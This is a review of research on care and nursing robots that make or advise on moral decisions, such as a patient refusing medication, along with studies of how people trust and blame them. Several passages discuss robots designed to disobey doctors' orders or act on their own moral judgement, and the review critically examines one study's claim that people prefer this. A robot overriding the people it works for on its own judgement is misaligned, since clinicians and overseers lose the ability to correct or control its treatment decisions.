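# Robots That Make or Advise on Moral Decisions in Medicine, and Whose Values People Trust Them to Follow

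## What robots decide and advise in medicine, and how trust in them is measured

Medical robots help care for patients by carrying, lifting, performing surgery, giving reminders or talking. Most of this work raises no moral question beyond safety. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how machines could act on moral considerations, have also designed robots and software for morally sensitive decisions, where accepted values conflict and competent people can disagree even when they agree on the medical facts. A common example is a care robot whose patient refuses a prescribed dose.

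Suppose the patient is a woman who lives at home, thinks clearly and refuses to take a tablet because it makes her dizzy. The robot has reminded her, and its camera shows that the tablet is still in the box. The robot could accept her refusal, ask again in half an hour, try to persuade her, or tell a nurse or a relative. If its arms were strong enough, it could also force her to take the tablet.

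Clinicians often analyse such conflicts with four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy means that the patient may choose or refuse treatment. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm her. Justice concerns who gets care when there is not enough for everybody. For the woman with the tablet, autonomy supports accepting her refusal, while beneficence supports asking again or persuading her. Non-maleficence counts against forcing her, and also against doing nothing if a missed dose is dangerous. Justice becomes relevant if a nurse has to drive out to see her, because another patient then has to wait.

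The principles have no fixed ranking, so they help identify the conflict but don't settle it. Professional codes give a little more guidance. According to Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, the International Council of Nurses expects nurses to respect a refusal and to give the patient the information she needs to decide well. Nurses should also consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment has weakened her capacity to decide. A reminder robot can supply the information, but judging capacity is harder. A camera image of an untouched pill doesn't even show whether the patient refused it or forgot it.

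The robot's role matters. An adviser recommends an action and a person chooses, a decider chooses the action, and an executor carries out someone else's order. A robot is an adviser if it suggests that a nurse telephone the patient, and a decider if it chooses to report rather than give a second reminder. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues wrote stories about a robot nurse that a doctor has ordered to medicate an unwilling patient, which makes the robot an executor if it obeys.

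A robot that carries out orders but can refuse some of them is partly a decider. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a robot that fetches things in a care home for elderly people and should "intelligently disobey" some requests. A resident with a mental condition might ask it for a knife in the dining room, or somebody might send it for another resident's wallet or medical records. Such a robot needs decision authority, the recognised power to make a choice that others then carry out or live with. A machine can also make choices without being granted that authority, because nobody checked its settings.

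### Robots at work and robots in experiments

The robots that hospitals and care homes use in 2025 and 2026 mostly do narrower jobs than making or advising on moral decisions. Wheeled machines deliver medicines, linen and meals. Surgeons control robotic arms from a console, so they still make the decisions during the operation. Some machines help carers lift patients. In care homes and private homes, small talking devices remind people about medicines and keep them company, and some of these devices now use language models to hold conversations.

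So far, robots that weigh a patient's refusal against her health exist only in simulations, design exercises and stories, though some of these are not far from present hardware. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a reference scenario in which a rehabilitation robot counts a patient's exercise repetitions with its camera, reminds her of her diet at mealtimes and collects her feedback by speech or on a tablet. The robot is constrained by nine rules, which express what Townsend and colleagues call social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Under one rule, the robot suspends a session and notifies the user if the exercises are causing her physical trouble. The designers leave severe physical trouble to the robot's ordinary mission program rather than the nine rules.

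Even a simple reminder device needs settings for how many times to repeat the reminder after a missed dose and whom to notify afterwards. Whoever chooses those settings decides in advance how the device will respond when a patient refuses a tablet.

### Whose values the machine could follow

At least seven parties have values that a machine could follow, and those parties can recommend different actions for the same tablet. The entries below are illustrations. Real families and hospitals disagree among themselves.

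| Party | What may matter most to that party | What the robot would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Feeling well and running her own life | Accept the refusal |
| Family | Her safety, and knowing how she is | Tell the daughter |
| Clinician | Whether the treatment suits her | Ask for the reason and pass it to the prescriber |
| Profession | An informed choice by a patient with capacity | Explain the risk, then accept |
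| Institution | Complete records and protection from liability | Log the refusal and report it to staff |
| Public | Fair use of nurses' time | Report only when a missed dose is dangerous |
| Manufacturer | Few complaints and lawsuits | Report every missed dose |

One way to choose among these parties is to ask who bought the robot. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) asked readers whether it should matter if a patient, a hospital or a worried relative had paid for the robot. In an earlier poll about self-driving cars, readers who wanted the car to put its passengers first had argued that it should protect them because they had bought it. This argument applies poorly to a robot that a hospital sends home with a patient, because a car's buyer usually rides in it, while the hospital that buys the robot is not the one taking the medication.

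A simulation shows how one machine can incorporate several parties' values. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, programmed a reminder robot and an elderly resident as software agents. The resident snoozes a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report her immediately to a care worker elsewhere, log the incident and reset its timer, or remind her again. A care worker reads the log several times a week, so logging only delays the report.

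The robot starts from two fixed rules: obey the user's instructions, and report any dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. For each possible action, it calculates a score for the resident's autonomy and a range of likely outcomes for her wellbeing. Reporting immediately gets the same autonomy penalty as disobeying her. Logging gets a positive autonomy score, and each further reminder gets a larger penalty than the last. The wellbeing outcomes are worse for more important medicines and after more missed doses. Normally the robot keeps to its rules. It may break one only if the action both fits the robot's "character" (adjustable weights for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks) and is supported by a library of expert judgements.

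Ramanayake and Nallur made the weights adjustable because ethical expectations differ from place to place, and a care provider could adjust the same robot for different homes. Values also come from the designers, who chose the rules and the penalty for reporting, and from a single practitioner with more than ten years in elder care, who supplied the expert judgements. When the software finds more than one action acceptable, the resident's own commands take priority, so she has some say, though she sets neither the rules nor the weights. The positive score for logging a missed dose also rests on the assumption that she meant to miss it, since leaving her alone does nothing for her autonomy if she forgot.

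### Trust, reliance and delegation

Whether a patient or nurse accepts such a robot depends partly on trust, a word that is also used for reliance and delegation. Trust here is a belief about what an agent is like and how it will behave when something is at stake. Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whether or not one claims to trust it. Delegation means letting the machine's choice take effect. One can easily occur without another. A nurse with too many patients may rely on a robot she distrusts by skipping the rooms it has not flagged. A hospital can delegate the handling of missed doses to a robot on behalf of patients who never agreed to it.

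Researchers on trust in automation long focused on whether a machine performs well. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) distinguishes this performance-based trust from relation-based trust, which depends on features such as sincerity and matters for robots that work closely with people. The woman with the tablet might trust the robot's performance but have little relation-based trust in it. She may be sure that it notices every missed dose, and therefore suspect it of informing on her.

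The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire that keeps the two apart. In the version that Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, published, people rate an agent on 16 words or phrases, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). The items form four scales:

- Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent
- Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous
- Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity
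- Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic

The score on each scale is the average of its four items. The average of the eight Reliable and Capable items gives capacity trust, and the average of the eight Ethical and Sincere items gives moral trust. Some researchers also average all 16 items into one general score, which can hide differences between capacity trust and moral trust. For example, a robot rated 6 on every capacity item and 2 on every moral item gets the same general score as a robot rated 4 on every item.

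Each item also has a "Does Not Fit" option for people who find it absurd to call a machine candid or principled. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, report that people choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral scales. The option prevents meaningless ratings, but because it is scored as missing, a robot's average moral trust score comes only from people who think the words can apply to it.

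Malle and Ullman derived the four scales from data, having expected only two dimensions. They gave participants 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent's ability or to trusting an agent not to put one at risk. The answers fell into four groups. In a second study, participants sorted 32 terms into labelled bins and largely reproduced the groups. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into their own unlabelled piles, and a fifth group appeared, benevolence, with words such as "caring" and "kind". The second version of the measure therefore has five scales and 20 items. The earlier 16-item version does not measure benevolence, which is obviously relevant to a care robot.

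It is less certain how far people use these distinctions when they judge a particular robot. Malle and Ullman concede that the scales correlate highly, often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis of ratings typically finds only two factors. The division into capacity and moral trust is therefore better supported than the division into four or five scales. They answer that scales which usually change together can still change by different amounts when people learn something specific. In Ullman's doctoral research, for example, news of an agent's kindness changed ratings on the benevolence scale more than on the others. Ullman and Malle had earlier run a similar test of the four original scales, with 798 participants in 32 conditions, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*.

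Nearly all of this work used text on a screen. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale built from online sorting tasks may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot, and the checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) records no reported test of validity. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small laboratory study, people met a 32-centimetre-tall humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust dropped sharply (p = 0.003), while performance trust showed no significant change (p = 0.07). This is some evidence that the measure separates the two kinds of trust. But technical faults had cut the sample from 24 people to 14, and with so few people a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust did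 not change.

### Blame and acceptability

Trust scores measure how people see the agent, so researchers who want a judgement of the act usually ask about blame or acceptability as well. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked people how much blame an assistant deserved for its advice, on a sliding bar from 0 (none at all) to 10 (the most possible), and then asked why. In their explanations, 38.9% of the 370 people who read about a robot rejected the idea that a robot could be a meaningful target of blame, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Excluding them makes sense for comparing degrees of blame, but it means the averages describe only people who are willing to blame a robot.

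To measure acceptability, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a list of statements from 1 to 7, then average the ratings. Laakasuo and colleagues used ten statements, including ones on whether the nurse's action was morally right or inhumane. Soares and colleagues used 16, with separate questions about responsibility and trustworthiness.

These measures can give opposite results. Soares and colleagues told 524 people about Lena, either a nurse or a nursing robot, whose patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena either respects the refusal or insists that the patient take it. Readers found respecting the refusal more acceptable (5.16 against 4.54), but rated Lena slightly more trustworthy when she insisted (5.37 against 5.11). The trust scale had three items, "reliable", "sincere" and "honest", which mix capacity trust with moral trust. Readers may simply have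 thought that an insistent nurse gets patients to take their medicine.

### What a vignette experiment can show

The Lena study is a vignette experiment, in which people read a short story with randomly varied details and judge the agent in it. Because participants are randomly assigned to read about a nurse or a robot, a difference in average ratings that is too large for chance can be attributed to that detail. The effect would be harder to isolate on a real ward, where robots and nurses would have different tasks and patients. A story also lets researchers study a refusal without putting a patient at risk.

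However, the readers are judging someone else's robot. Only 11.5% of the participants in the Lena study had ever needed healthcare assistance themselves, although 43.9% had cared for someone at home. The researchers recruited them through social networks and acquaintances. The story is set in 2035 and the robot is imaginary, so Soares and colleagues showed readers six pictures of robots to find out which kind each had in mind. Most readers (84.1%) called the situation realistic, but they read the story only once and had nothing at stake.

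On a ward, nurses see the same robot every day, learn its errors, get tired of its alerts and answer for what happens to the patient, all of which affect how much they rely on it. A trustworthiness rating of 5.37 doesn't show whether they would check its work. To find that out, researchers would have to record how often nurses go to the patient after the robot reports a missed dose, how often they check the box themselves, and whether they still check it after the robot has gone a month without a mistake.

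## A robot nurse ordered to medicate a patient who refuses

Laakasuo and colleagues used a story to compare how people judge robot and human nurses. In the story, a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient who refuses, and the nurse can either force the drug on the patient or disobey. They first read it to residents of Finnish care homes, then ran four experiments in which they varied the nurse, the decision and some other details. The abstract gives 2,150 participants for the experiments, but the four samples in the article add up to 2,103 recruits, of whom 1,884 remained after exclusions.

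The story takes place in a Finnish university hospital in 2035. The patient is already in involuntary treatment, and the chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take the medicine. The nurse knows, from experience or from a medical database, that this patient could do without it, which tilts the story towards disobedience. In one ending the nurse forces the patient to take the medicine, and in the other the nurse defies the physician and leaves the patient unmedicated. Readers never learn what the illness is, why the patient refuses or whether the patient can think clearly.

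### What care-home residents feared

Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine homes in southern Finland. The residents heard only the version in which the robot forces the drug on the patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this loss that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily activities felt more threatened than those who needed the most care. A few in the latter group supposed they would get used to anything.

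The interviewer then asked how the residents would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought that would be worse, because a human would be violating the patient's wishes on purpose. Many others found a human less frightening, since she could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient. A 91-year-old woman worried that with a robot she wouldn't know whether the doctor had ordered the treatment. Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication, and about half said a human nurse would be responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but adamant that it wasn't the robot.

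The interviews suggest that one reason to object to a robot in particular is that the patient has nobody to question or plead with. None of the residents heard an ending in which the robot disobeyed, so the interviews don't show what they would have thought of that.

### The four experiments

For the first experiment (Study 2 in the article), the researchers set up a small laboratory in a public library in Espoo. They randomly gave each of 135 visitors one of four versions of the story, in which either a human or a robot nurse forced the medication on the patient or respected the refusal. Visitors rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on the ten-statement scale. The robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human for forcing the medication (p = 0.001), but the two scored about the same for respecting the refusal.

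The later experiments repeated this comparison, and each added a detail that might explain the difference. The article shows average ratings only in a graph, so the table gives the differences between those averages.

| Experiment | People analysed | Added detail | How much lower the robot scored for forcing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135 library visitors | None | 0.97 |
| Study 3 | 981 people online | Nurse is competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
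| Study 4 | 268 library visitors | Patient lives or dies | 0.56 if the patient lives, 0.70 if the patient dies |
| Study 5 | 500 people online | Doctor is a human or an AI | About 0.7 |

Laakasuo and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.44 for Study 5, but the test statistic reported with it fits a difference about half that size. The coefficient is probably the sum of the gap under a human doctor and the gap under an AI doctor.

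Study 3 tested whether readers rated the robot lower for using force because they assumed robots were bad at nursing. Readers saw one extra sentence describing the nurse either as very precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. Competent nurses got better ratings overall, but the praised robot still scored lower for using force than the equally praised human. Assumed incompetence therefore can't explain the whole gap.

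In an exception from the same experiment, readers rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for disobeying. Perhaps they wanted a bad nurse to leave the decision to somebody better qualified. They did not show this preference for an incompetent robot, although a robot's constant mistakes are just as good a reason to defer to the doctor. In a variant with 403 members of Finnish student unions, readers also preferred obedience from a human nurse whom colleagues disliked, and they had no overall preference for respecting the patient's refusal. The disliked robot in that variant had a poor battery and needed constant updates, which are technical problems rather than character flaws.

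In Study 4 the story ended a day later, with the patient either unchanged or dead from a sudden illness that the text didn't connect to the nurse's decision. Readers rated both kinds of nurse lower when the patient died, whatever the nurse had decided. Philosophers call this moral luck, when people judge an agent by results the agent didn't control. The robot's disadvantage for using force remained in both endings. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that readers weren't reacting to a belief that the robot's decision did more harm. But an unconnected death is a weak test of that belief, because a reader can think a robot is more likely to injure a struggling patient even if this patient is fine the next day.

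Study 5 replaced the chief physician with an advanced AI in half of the stories. Readers did not penalise a robot further for forcibly medicating the patient on an AI's orders, which suggests that they did not mainly object to having no human in the chain of command. They were somewhat more favourable to respecting the refusal when the order came from an AI, and they rated disobedience highest when a robot disobeyed an AI doctor.

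None of these variations removes a difference in how the two nurses are described. In the English text for Study 3, the human nurse "decides" to force the medicine, while the robot "calculates" that force is better. The human knows about the drug from experience and the robot from a database. Calculating may sound colder than deciding, so some of the gap could come from the verbs. The researchers note that the Finnish original, which the library visitors read, is more balanced than their translation.

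### Two findings of different strength

The article reports that people preferred nurses who respected the refusal, and that they accepted force less from a robot than from a human. The second finding is more consistent, since the robot scored lower than the human for using force in every experiment. The preference for respecting the refusal was much stronger when the nurse was a robot. If the groups were of roughly equal size, the published statistics imply that respecting the refusal raised the robot's rating by about 1.1 points and the human's by about 0.2 in Study 2, and by about 1.6 and 0.5 points respectively in Study 5.

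These are comparisons between ratings, and the scale has no point at which an act becomes acceptable. *Can robots have morals?*, a University of Helsinki press release about the research, nevertheless states that people accepted forced medication by a human nurse and found it unacceptable from a robot. It also reports that readers held the human more responsible than the robot when the patient died. The journal article does not include the responsibility result, because it leaves the data on responsibility and trust for a later paper.

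### A nurse who insists without using force

Soares and colleagues adapted the story for Portuguese and Brazilian participants and found no significant difference in moral acceptance between the robot and the human (p = 0.375). Participants' preference for respecting the refusal was about equally strong for both. The robot's average acceptance rating was 5.07 when it respected the refusal and 4.54 when it insisted.

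The two stories differ in several ways that could explain this. In the Portuguese-language version, the patient is at home with a physical illness and no cognitive problems, and Lena insists only in words. Being held down by a robot is more frightening than being told what to do by one, so the robot's body may matter only when it uses force. The human Lena also follows medical instructions from an AI system, which weakens the contrast between nurse and machine.

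Each participant read one of eight versions, because Soares and colleagues also varied how Lena argued. She either stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of leaving it. The combinations produced these results:

- **Responsibility.** People held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), whatever the decision. The type of nurse accounted for about 12% of the variation in these ratings, after allowing for the other factors.
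- **Warmth.** The human seemed slightly warmer than the robot (4.28 against 3.98). The decision mattered far more: a nurse who respected the refusal scored 4.88, and one who insisted scored 3.39.
- **Competence.** Insisting made the nurse seem a little more competent (5.14 against 4.83), and being a robot made no significant difference.
- **Trustworthiness.** Robot and human again scored about the same. Insisting raised trustworthiness only when Lena talked about the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01).

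The higher trust in an insistent nurse therefore comes from the versions in which she gave the patient an encouraging reason. The effect is small, explaining about 1% of the variation. It would be a poor basis for programming a robot to overrule patients, especially since people also rated the insistent nurse about a point and a half lower on warmth.

### Repeating the request, telling someone and restraining the patient

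Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier survey that covered more of the options between accepting a refusal and using force. Its 223 respondents, all apparently in the United States, read about Annie, who won't take her medicine and will fall ill as a result. For each of eight illnesses, they marked which of twelve actions they would permit a care robot to take. Six actions threatened Annie's privacy, such as recording her refusal or informing a doctor, and six threatened her autonomy, from repeating the request to physically restraining her. The illnesses were all nonfatal and ranged from very mild conditions to severe depression, acute schizophrenia and advanced Parkinson's disease.

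Respondents widely approved of repeating the request and rejected restraint for every illness. Their views on many of the actions between these two depended on how severe the illness was. For the three worst illnesses, they agreed that the robot could record the refusal and tell a doctor or someone Annie trusted, and for acute schizophrenia they agreed that doing nothing was wrong. They disagreed about how far the robot could limit a severely ill patient's freedom in ways milder than restraint. At least three quarters of respondents gave the same answer for only about half of the combinations of action and illness.

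This survey matches the Finnish and Portuguese-language results on one point: people think worse of a care robot the harder it presses a patient. It also suggests that the experiments left out the effect of danger to the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues told readers that the drug was dispensable, and Soares and colleagues never named the illness, so neither team could see whether approval of the refusal would fall as the danger rose. The survey did not include a human nurse, so it cannot show whether people hold robots to a stricter standard.

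Two later projects took up that question directly. Designers of ethical robots commonly assume that whatever is right for a human carer is right for a robot. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023) used surveys to test this assumption in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?* Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024) continued with social care robots in a paper whose title states its conclusion, *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*. Together with the result from Portugal and Brazil, this makes it unlikely that people judge care robots more harshly in general. The good evidence that people judge robots and humans differently comes from Laakasuo and colleagues' finding on physical force.

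### What the robot looks like

These stories include no picture of the robot, so each reader imagines one. When Soares and colleagues showed their six pictures, about half of the people who had read about a robot chose one of the two most human-looking machines. Those who pictured a more human robot also found its conduct slightly more acceptable (a correlation of 0.14) and the robot more competent (0.23). People who already like robots may imagine more human-looking ones, so these correlations don't show that a human face would make a nursing robot more acceptable.

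Appearance can also work against a robot. People often find a machine that looks almost human creepy, a reaction called the uncanny valley. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed 624 people a picture of a human or one of four robots and asked how moral its choices were in a set of life-and-death dilemmas. Participants rated the creepier robots lower than the others for sacrificing one person to save several, and higher for refusing to. This interaction between appearance and choice was weak (p = 0.03), and it disappeared in a second study that used symbolic faces instead of realistic pictures. The dilemmas did not involve nursing, but a hospital that chose a lifelike robot to reassure patients would still risk unsettling some of them.

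### Whether a robot should be able to disobey a doctor

Laakasuo and colleagues infer from their results that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles such as autonomy. Laakasuo describes research on military decisions that gives this some support, in which people blamed an AI less than a human pilot for refusing an order to launch a missile strike that could harm bystanders. People may see a machine as less bound by loyalty to its superiors, and so forgive its disobedience more easily.

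In the nursing story, respecting the patient and disobeying the doctor are the same act, so the story can't establish that preference. Readers who approved may have liked the robot's independence or only disliked seeing a patient overpowered. The researchers mention a general preference for humane treatment as a possible explanation. Testing this would require a version in which the doctor orders the robot to leave the patient alone and it uses force anyway. If readers condemned that robot as strongly as the one that forcibly medicated the patient on orders, obedience would have little to do with their judgement.

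Approving of one act of disobedience also doesn't mean wanting a robot that can disobey, since such a robot could disobey when it is wrong. In the story, the researchers made the database correct about the drug. On a ward, a doctor may know that this patient relapsed the last time she stopped the medicine, while the database lists the drug as optional. Each reader judged one ending, and the researchers didn't ask whether a hospital should buy a robot that can overrule its physicians. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if they had to choose explicitly between the two policies.

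The robot could also leave the dose within reach, tell the physician that the patient has refused and wait for a person to come, rather than use force or defy the order. That would protect the patient from the robot without giving the robot the final decision on treatment. A robot with no means of restraining patients would satisfy most of the readers' objections without needing moral reasoning.

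Designers who want robots to refuse some orders have proposed giving them different amounts of discretion. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* proposes that the robot should reason explicitly about the consequences of a request, refuse if they are bad, and suggest another solution where it can. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* gives the robot less discretion, because designers write a default rule and list its exceptions in advance. For example, the robot may share a patient's data unless she hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. Four academic experts reviewed the rules one by one, and one of them contributed another rule for a patient who complains during exercise.

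For medicines, a default of this kind might be to offer each dose as prescribed, with an exception that the robot stops and informs the prescriber if the patient clearly refuses. Doctors, nurses and patients could read that exception and object to it before the robot reached the ward, which they couldn't do if the robot decided for itself at the bedside to withhold a dose. The drawback is that somebody has to think of each exception beforehand, and the robot will follow the default in any situation nobody foresaw.

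### Compulsory treatment, lost capacity and emergencies

A patient's refusal doesn't always rule out treatment. *The psychiatric mental health nurse's ethical considerations* (Manderius, Clintståhl and colleagues, 2023) summarises Sweden's law on compulsory psychiatric care. The person must have a serious mental disorder, need round-the-clock psychiatric care that nobody can provide in another way, and either oppose the care or be unable, because of their mental state, to take a position on it. An intellectual disability alone isn't enough.

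Under such a law, the patient's objection is one of the conditions for forced treatment, so a robot that treated every refusal as final would sometimes block lawful treatment. The patient in the Finnish story is in involuntary care, and the doctor's order may well be legal. The nurse can still have a good reason to hesitate, because permission to treat somebody against their will doesn't make every dose necessary, and the dose in the story is unnecessary.

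Manderius and colleagues interviewed twelve psychiatric nurses in southern Sweden about how they decide whether to use coercion. All of them saw it as a serious threat to the patient's autonomy but considered it sometimes necessary. One called it a last resort. The nurses said that when they have to give a forced injection, they try to limit the damage by letting the patient choose where on the body to have it, who gives it and who stays in the room afterwards. If men have abused the patient, only women take part. Some nurses said that patients may be grateful later, but the researchers interviewed no patients.

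The nurses make coercion bearable largely by explaining, negotiating and staying with the patient, and the Finnish care-home residents doubted that a robot could do any of this. Somebody who accepts forced treatment from such a nurse but not from a robot may be responding to a real difference in care, even when the drug and the legal authority are the same. The stories can't confirm this, because the human nurse in them doesn't explain anything either, though readers may have assumed that the nurse was kind.

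Patients who lack the capacity to decide raise a different problem, which Soares and colleagues excluded by making their patient of sound mind. A man who is delirious from an infection may refuse an antibiotic because he believes it is poison, and accepting his refusal would protect a wish he wouldn't have if he were well. In an emergency, a patient may be unable to refuse or consent. Laakasuo and colleagues mention an unconscious patient with internal bleeding who may die if surgeons wait for consent. People's approval of a robot that lets a conscious patient refuse a dispensable drug doesn't show what they would approve of in either case. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, still lists as open questions whether a robot may ever act without consent to protect someone, and who should decide for people with cognitive impairments.

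### How much public approval should count

There are good reasons to survey the public. People who fear a robot may avoid the hospital that uses it, and patients have to live with the rules its designers choose. A survey also makes those rules visible so that others can dispute them, which is harder when a manufacturer sets them privately. The answers about physical restraint are consistent enough to be a strong reason against building a robot that restrains patients.

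The ratings are less reliable as a guide to right conduct. In Study 4, readers thought worse of a nurse's decision when the patient later died of an unrelated cause, and no hospital would want its policy on refusals to change because of a coincidence. Judgements also shifted with whether colleagues liked the human nurse, which has no bearing on a patient's right to refuse. Even if most people approved of forcing a drug on patients who can decide for themselves, that wouldn't give the nurse a right to do it.

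The choice of respondents also matters. The experiments used library visitors, students, online volunteers and the researchers' acquaintances, and none of the teams set out to recruit psychiatric patients or the nurses who treat them. Researchers can check lay opinion by putting the same case to specialists. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, with a robot that helps an older adult sort pills. They asked ordinary adults what they thought was right, and ethics experts what formal theories such as Kantian ethics and the ethics of care would recommend. When the older adult was sorting badly, the public's answers and the experts' readings of most theories both tended against letting the robot deceive the person about it. Forced treatment is harder than cases where the public and experts agree, because the Swedish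 nurses regard it as sometimes necessary, while the survey respondents wouldn't allow a robot to restrain a patient even in acute schizophrenia. Both views can be respected if the robot calls a nurse and leaves any use of force to her.

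## A robot asked for advice on whether to sacrifice one person for several

A robot that leaves a decision to a clinician may still have to advise her. Suppose a doctor with one free intensive care bed asks a robot whether to give it to a patient she is already treating or to another who is more likely to survive. Suppose also that people expect a machine to go by the chances of survival, but accept that a doctor puts her own patient first. The robot could recommend the patient more likely to survive, which Starr and colleagues would call egocentric advice because it follows the norms for the adviser. It could instead recommend the doctor's own patient, which would be allocentric advice because it follows the norms for the person who asked.

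Each kind of advice has a drawback. The doctor is responsible for acting on the recommendation, so egocentric advice may lead her to do something that people would forgive in a machine but not in her. With allocentric advice, the robot may recommend an act that people would condemn if the robot did it, and they may condemn the recommendation too. Both policies also take public expectations as the standard. If people have no good reason to expect different conduct from robots and doctors, a robot that bases its advice on those different expectations only passes on a prejudice.

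### The runaway train

The problem arises only if people hold robots and humans to different standards. The main evidence that they do comes from people's judgments of a story set in a coal mine. A repairman, or in some versions an advanced repair robot, is checking the mine's rail switches and notices that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If it is switched to a side track, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill a single miner working there with a headset on. Readers learn whether the repairman or robot switched the train, and then judge that decision.

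Switching the train is the utilitarian choice because it has the best overall outcome. Not switching it fits deontological ethics, which holds that some acts, such as killing, are wrong even when they would prevent more deaths.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people morally judge robots and humans in such a dilemma, using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to switch a train so that it killed one miner instead of several, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it, and it was the other way round for the robot.

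Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found this asymmetry again in three further studies, but only under some conditions. They illustrated the story with drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer. The asymmetry appeared for the mechanical robot but not for the humanoid one, so readers of the unillustrated story had probably imagined something mechanical. Earlier work in the same laboratory had shown that the asymmetry can also disappear if the text emphasises the victim, for example by having the robot "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto a side rail. A designer who wanted to follow public expectations might therefore find that they differ between robots with a face and robots without one.

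The pattern does not seem to be limited to Americans, who made up all the early samples. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared participants in the United States and Japan and described the two groups' blame judgements as parallel.

It is less clear that people want robots to maximise the number of survivors. In the mine scenario, the utilitarian choice is also the only one that requires action, so participants may just expect a robot to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments (3,752 participants) on a rescue in which the robot or human has to act either way. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

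People may judge humans and machines alike when one norm clearly applies. For *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham wrote stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human or machine either kept or violated a norm. Readers blamed violators more, by about the same margin for humans and machines. In the mining dilemma, readers must first decide which norm applies, and they may treat robots differently at that step.

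### Blame for recommending the sacrifice

Starr and colleagues turned the mining dilemma into a story about advice, in which an assistant recommends either sacrificing the one miner or leaving the train alone. The assistant was either a human or a robot, which made four versions. They recruited 555 people, who rated how much they blamed and trusted the assistant, from 0 to 7.

If the earlier asymmetry carries over to advice, the two hypotheses predict different results for a robot but the same result for a human, because the same norms apply to humans whether they advise or decide.

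| Adviser | More blame if egocentric norms apply | More blame if allocentric norms apply | Advice that people judged more favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | For advising against the sacrifice | For advising the sacrifice | Sacrifice the one |
| Human | For advising the sacrifice | For advising the sacrifice | Sacrifice the one |

People judged both the robot and the human adviser more favourably when they recommended saving the four. The egocentric hypothesis predicts this result for the robot, but the result for the human contradicts both hypotheses. Perhaps participants expected everyone, human or robot, to save the four. If so, egocentric and allocentric advice would be the same, and the experiment can't show which kind people want from a robot.

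The exclusions make the comparison between the two advisers harder to interpret. The researchers left out 38.9% for refusing to blame a robot, a larger share than the roughly 30% who dismissed the idea of a moral machine in the earlier mining studies. Participants who read about a human could not be excluded for this reason, so their group still includes people who would have dismissed the robot. The two groups may therefore differ in more than the adviser they read about. The comparison between the robot's two recommendations is safer, provided that the exclusions removed similar people from both groups.

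### Advice judged as if it were a decision

In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler account, "advice as decision", in which people blame an adviser about as much as they would if the adviser had made the decision. A robot that recommends leaving the train alone gets roughly the blame it would get for doing so itself. This favours egocentric advice if the aim is to protect the robot's reputation, but such advice does not help the person who has to live with having followed it.

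The first of Hanson and colleagues' two experiments is probably not new evidence. It has 555 participants, the same number as the 2021 experiment. Starr, Malle and Williams co-wrote both papers, and the same assistant is thanked in both. The newer paper's abstract doesn't mention reusing data, so this remains an inference, but it would be unwise to count the two results as independent. They also conflict somewhat. The older studies found that people blamed a human more for switching the train, so "advice as decision" would predict more blame for a human who recommends switching it, but people in the 2021 experiment leaned toward blaming that human less.

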